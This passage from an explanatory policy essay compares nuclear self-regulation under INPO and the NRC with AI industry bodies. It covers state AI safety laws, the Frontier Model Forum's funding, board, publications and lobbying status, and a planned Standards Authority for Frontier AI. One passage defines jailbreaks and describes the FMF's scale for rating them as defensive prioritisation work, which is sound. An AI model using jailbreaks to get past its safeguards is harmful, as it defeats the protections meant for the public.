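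The suit gives AI companies a new reason to keep safety evaluation away from policy, because such plaintiffs would have less to quote from a body that only inspected its members. But separating the two would not remove the antitrust problem. If a bad grade from a body run by competitors could take a company's model off the market, as a grade of 5 from INPO could close a plant, that company might have a stronger case than the subscribers do. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI safety work but welcomed guidance from regulators.

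The regulatory backstop for AI consists largely of state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes two. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

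These laws could expose problems that companies would rather hide, and the Illinois audits may eventually do some of what INPO does. But they rely on disclosure, audits and fines, not on an operating licence that a regulator can suspend. That difference matters because a shutdown can cost far more than a fine. The Peach Bottom shutdown cost about 200 times as much as the $1.25 million fine the NRC imposed on the plant's owners in 1988, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called the largest in the agency's history.

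### Why anyone believes the grades

People who favour separation can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that liability, insurance and the NRC explain why utilities obey INPO, but not why anyone believes its findings. The insurer can use INPO's grades to set premiums only if the grades are honest, and the NRC relies on INPO to accredit training. If either suspected INPO of grading plants generously to help a campaign in Congress, INPO would lose much of the leverage that insurance and regulation give it.

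This is a good reply, but staying out of lobbying did not by itself make INPO candid. In its early years INPO sent its plant reports to the whole industry, and Rees found them so tactful that INPO officials seemed to be "pulling their punches" to avoid upsetting the chief executives. INPO later restricted each report to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, a former INPO president, says discussions then became more open.

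The insurer and the NRC also have their own engineers, so they don't have to rely entirely on INPO. Nuclear News reported that Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chairman, was working at INPO on loan from a utility when President Trump nominated him to the commission in 2025. That experience could make his praise for INPO better informed or too generous.

Separating safety evaluation from lobbying matters more to people who cannot check safety for themselves, such as legislators and a plant's neighbours. An AI safety body would have to persuade more such people, because American AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors.

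## What the Frontier Model Forum does about policy

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a joint safety body for AI developers, but it doesn't inspect anyone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were its members as of June 2026. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) outside the FMF.

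The Frontier Model Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe dangers to the public, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

### Who runs it and who pays

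Members' fees fund the FMF. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue as $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The FMF's 2025 revenue is less than 3% of INPO's budget and would not pay for many inspections on INPO's scale.

Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the FMF under a board with one representative from each member. At least four of the six representatives have jobs in policy or public affairs. For example, Michael Sellitto is Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Owen Larter heads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind. INPO's board, by contrast, consists of utility executives. Some of the people who oversee the FMF therefore also manage their companies' relations with governments, though this doesn't make the FMF a lobby.

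The founders said in 2023 that they would set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. The 2025 annual report lists only the six company representatives.

### What the FMF produces

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is written guidance. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and securing AI agents. Several deal with "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which a company sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies decide for themselves how far to follow this advice.

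The FMF also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding members set up with philanthropists. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test of how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. The FMF does not use the tests that the fund's recipients build to rank its members.

The FMF does resemble INPO in one respect. INPO passes lessons from one plant to the others, and in March 2025 the FMF's members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and newly dangerous capabilities. The FMF's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had begun to share such information.

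But neither the annual report nor the list of publications describes the FMF inspecting, grading or disciplining a member. A member must demonstrate a "track record of safety" through its documents, review processes and research. The FMF does not describe any later visits to check that the member has maintained this record.

The closest thing to an INPO grade is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the jailbreak and how easily someone could discover it. The FMF is taking public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026. An outsider could conceivably use the scale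 to compare companies by counting the serious jailbreaks in each one's models, but the FMF presents it only as a way to decide which problems to fix first.

So the FMF has no inspectors whose findings a lobbyist could soften. Its guidance could still settle at the lowest common denominator, because the FMF develops it with its members. For example, the FMF says its May 2025 brief on biological risks reflects an emerging industry consensus on when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Agreement among all six companies doesn't show that a threshold is good, since they might accept it only because it inconveniences none of them.

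### Lobby or technical adviser?

Many people took the FMF for a lobby from the start. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, reported in Fortune that the companies had formed a trade organisation to help craft regulation, under a headline that described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan did not think this disqualified the FMF from advising governments. He said lawmakers would need the companies' technical knowledge and were responsible for resisting undue influence.

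In their announcement, the Forum's founders listed "collaborating with policymakers" among their aims, alongside collaborating with academics, civil society and other companies. The stated purpose was to share knowledge about risks. They also hoped to "support and feed into" government initiatives such as the G7's work on AI. These aims do not amount to a plan to campaign for particular laws, though the Forum will presumably influence the initiatives it contributes to.

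The FMF now says on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". This restriction is voluntary, since the FMF has the same tax status as NEI and could lobby freely. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee, also says that the FMF has a policy against lobbying. Neither statement defines lobbying, and whether the FMF does it depends heavily on the definition.

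### What the FMF asked for in 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) is a good document for testing the claim. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited public comment while preparing a national AI Action Plan, and the FMF replied on 14 March 2025 with three groups of requests.

It wanted the government to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security, including better ways to measure what AI systems can do and manage their risks. It recommended the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and the Energy Department's national laboratories for this work. It asked the United States to lead the development of international AI standards and cooperate more closely with foreign testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also asked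 for continued testing of AI for national security risks, with new testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories and closer coordination among the security agencies.

The FMF praised programmes in which companies voluntarily let government experts evaluate their models, but did not say what should happen if a company refused. It did not ask for compulsory tests, lighter regulation, protection from lawsuits or relief from state laws.

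This is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word, though a mild case. An organisation funded by six companies, which it names in a footnote, was trying to influence what the government spent money on and how it dealt with other countries. The companies stood to benefit from public testing because government experts know things about weapons that AI developers don't, and the developers could not easily buy that help. They also stood to benefit from common international standards, which would spare them from meeting a different set in each country. The public might well benefit too, but the same is true of many things lobbyists ask for.

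The submission is also unusually political for the FMF. The FMF's other four listed comments went to NIST or to the government's AI testing centre at NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They dealt with narrower matters, such as the security of AI agents and a draft standard for testing. Someone who read only those four would probably call the FMF a technical adviser.

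### What the law counts

The result is different under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which determines who must register as a federal lobbyist. The Act's text, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, programmes or policies, or about certain appointments. An association that lobbies through its own staff counts as its own client. Covered officials include everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

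Under that definition alone, the FMF's submission would be a lobbying contact, but the Act lists 19 exceptions. One covers responses to a request for public comments in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, if they are sent to the official named in the request. Another covers written comments filed in a public proceeding. The FMF was responding to such a request, so legally its submission was not lobbying.

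These exceptions make sense in a disclosure law, because such comments are usually public anyway. But they also make the law a poor measure of influence. For example, NEI could send the NRC its whole list of demands as a public comment, and it would not count as a lobbying contact.

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an exempt communication, such as a comment, becomes a "lobbying activity" if it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts. If FMF staff had followed up the submission with private calls urging White House officials to adopt it, the calls would have been lobbying contacts, and work on the submission might have counted as lobbying too.

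Even then, the FMF might not have had to register. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register only if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and has an employee who both makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period. An employee could press senators' staff about a bill several times a year without their employer having to register, so an organisation's absence from the register is weak evidence that it doesn't lobby. The Act also covers only federal policy, whereas most binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws.

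Testimony to Congress is also exempt. Meserole's testimony from June 2026 shows how hard it is to give advice without taking sides. He promised in it to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", but later said that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". The FMF runs one of the existing channels. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public may see information that companies volunteer to the government.

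His warning about "adversarial distillation" concerns the members' commercial interests more directly. A rival can copy many of a powerful model's abilities by training a cheaper model on its answers, against the terms of service. Meserole argued that the copy doesn't come with the original's safeguards, which is a real safety problem. But companies that have spent billions on their models would want the government to stop the copying even if it were safe. An INPO official in a similar position might have said less, as Jeff Place did about radiation limits.

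### The members' own lobbying

The FMF's members have their own lobbyists, so they don't need it to lobby for them. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025. That was a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and 168% more than three years earlier. The figures cover every company and group that lobbied on AI, so the FMF's members account for only part of them.

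The members' chief executives also make their own policy proposals to governments, and these proposals differ. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared three of them in July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

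Meta's position on regulation was further from the others'. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been trying to set up a regulatory framework with the government, and the White House had drafted an executive order that would have created a joint public-private regulator for AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李, says that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it.

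If the FMF had lobbied for the order, Meta would have been paying for a campaign against its own position, as NextEra was when it left NEI. The FMF therefore has a practical reason not to lobby on issues that divide its members. Their lack of a common view also limits what the FMF can say about the largest question of AI policy.

### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the six members are now planning another body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is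 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, and its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees, but the law requires every brokerage firm to belong to it in order to trade, as Thomas explains. FINRA writes binding rules, examines its members and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Firms can appeal against FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to the courts.

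According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have made. These plans go well beyond the FMF's guidance, and the work on voluntary promises might eventually resemble INPO's.

In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or who could join. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though they might add them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers or the backing of a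 regulator, SAFA would lack most of what makes brokers obey FINRA.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has an obvious interest, but his complaint is reasonable. Companies that decide which models need testing, and who may test them, could make it harder for newcomers to compete. 李 also cites a sceptic who had worked with the FMF and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worries without solving the problem.

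None of these reports mentions a rule on whether SAFA may lobby. FINRA offers little guidance because SAFA would have no supervising agency like the SEC. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts officials of financial self-regulators when they deal with their supervising agency about their regulatory duties, so FINRA can discuss its rules with the SEC without making lobbying contacts. The exemption doesn't extend to Congress. If SAFA's staff privately urged White House officials to turn its standards into federal policy, that would ordinarily be lobbying.

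### A forum with legal powers

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposed a stronger version in Lawfare in April 2026, before Hassabis published his plan. Under this proposal, Congress would create an agency to supervise the industry's self-regulator, and would require every AI company above a certain size to join the self-regulator. The agency would then recognise the FMF as that self-regulator. Each member would have a seat on the FMF's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

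If a company's new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the FMF's rules would require the company to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the company released the model anyway, the FMF could suspend it and fine the company, and the agency could have power to step in if the FMF did nothing. Small changes to the tests could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them. The rules could therefore keep up with the technology better than legislation does.

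Thomas's main argument is that a company that spends longer on safety testing loses customers to one that doesn't, and that a rule binding all of them removes that disadvantage. A voluntary body can't do this, because the company most tempted to skimp on testing can stay out. Thomas also thinks that legal authority would protect the companies from antitrust claims when they agree on common standards.

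Thomas calls the FMF a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. The term is generous, because the FMF has never published a binding rule. To become a full SRO, it would have to hire inspectors and punish the companies that fund it. FINRA has more than 3,000 members and can withstand losing one, while an AI version might have a dozen, each with a great deal of political influence. Thomas recognises this danger and proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

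Thomas argues that tech companies already shape AI policy behind closed doors and that formal rulemaking, with public comments and a government veto, would be more open. That is probably true for the rules that go through this process. But the companies could still lobby Congress about how much power the FMF and its supervisor should have, and nothing in Thomas's proposal would stop the FMF from doing the same.
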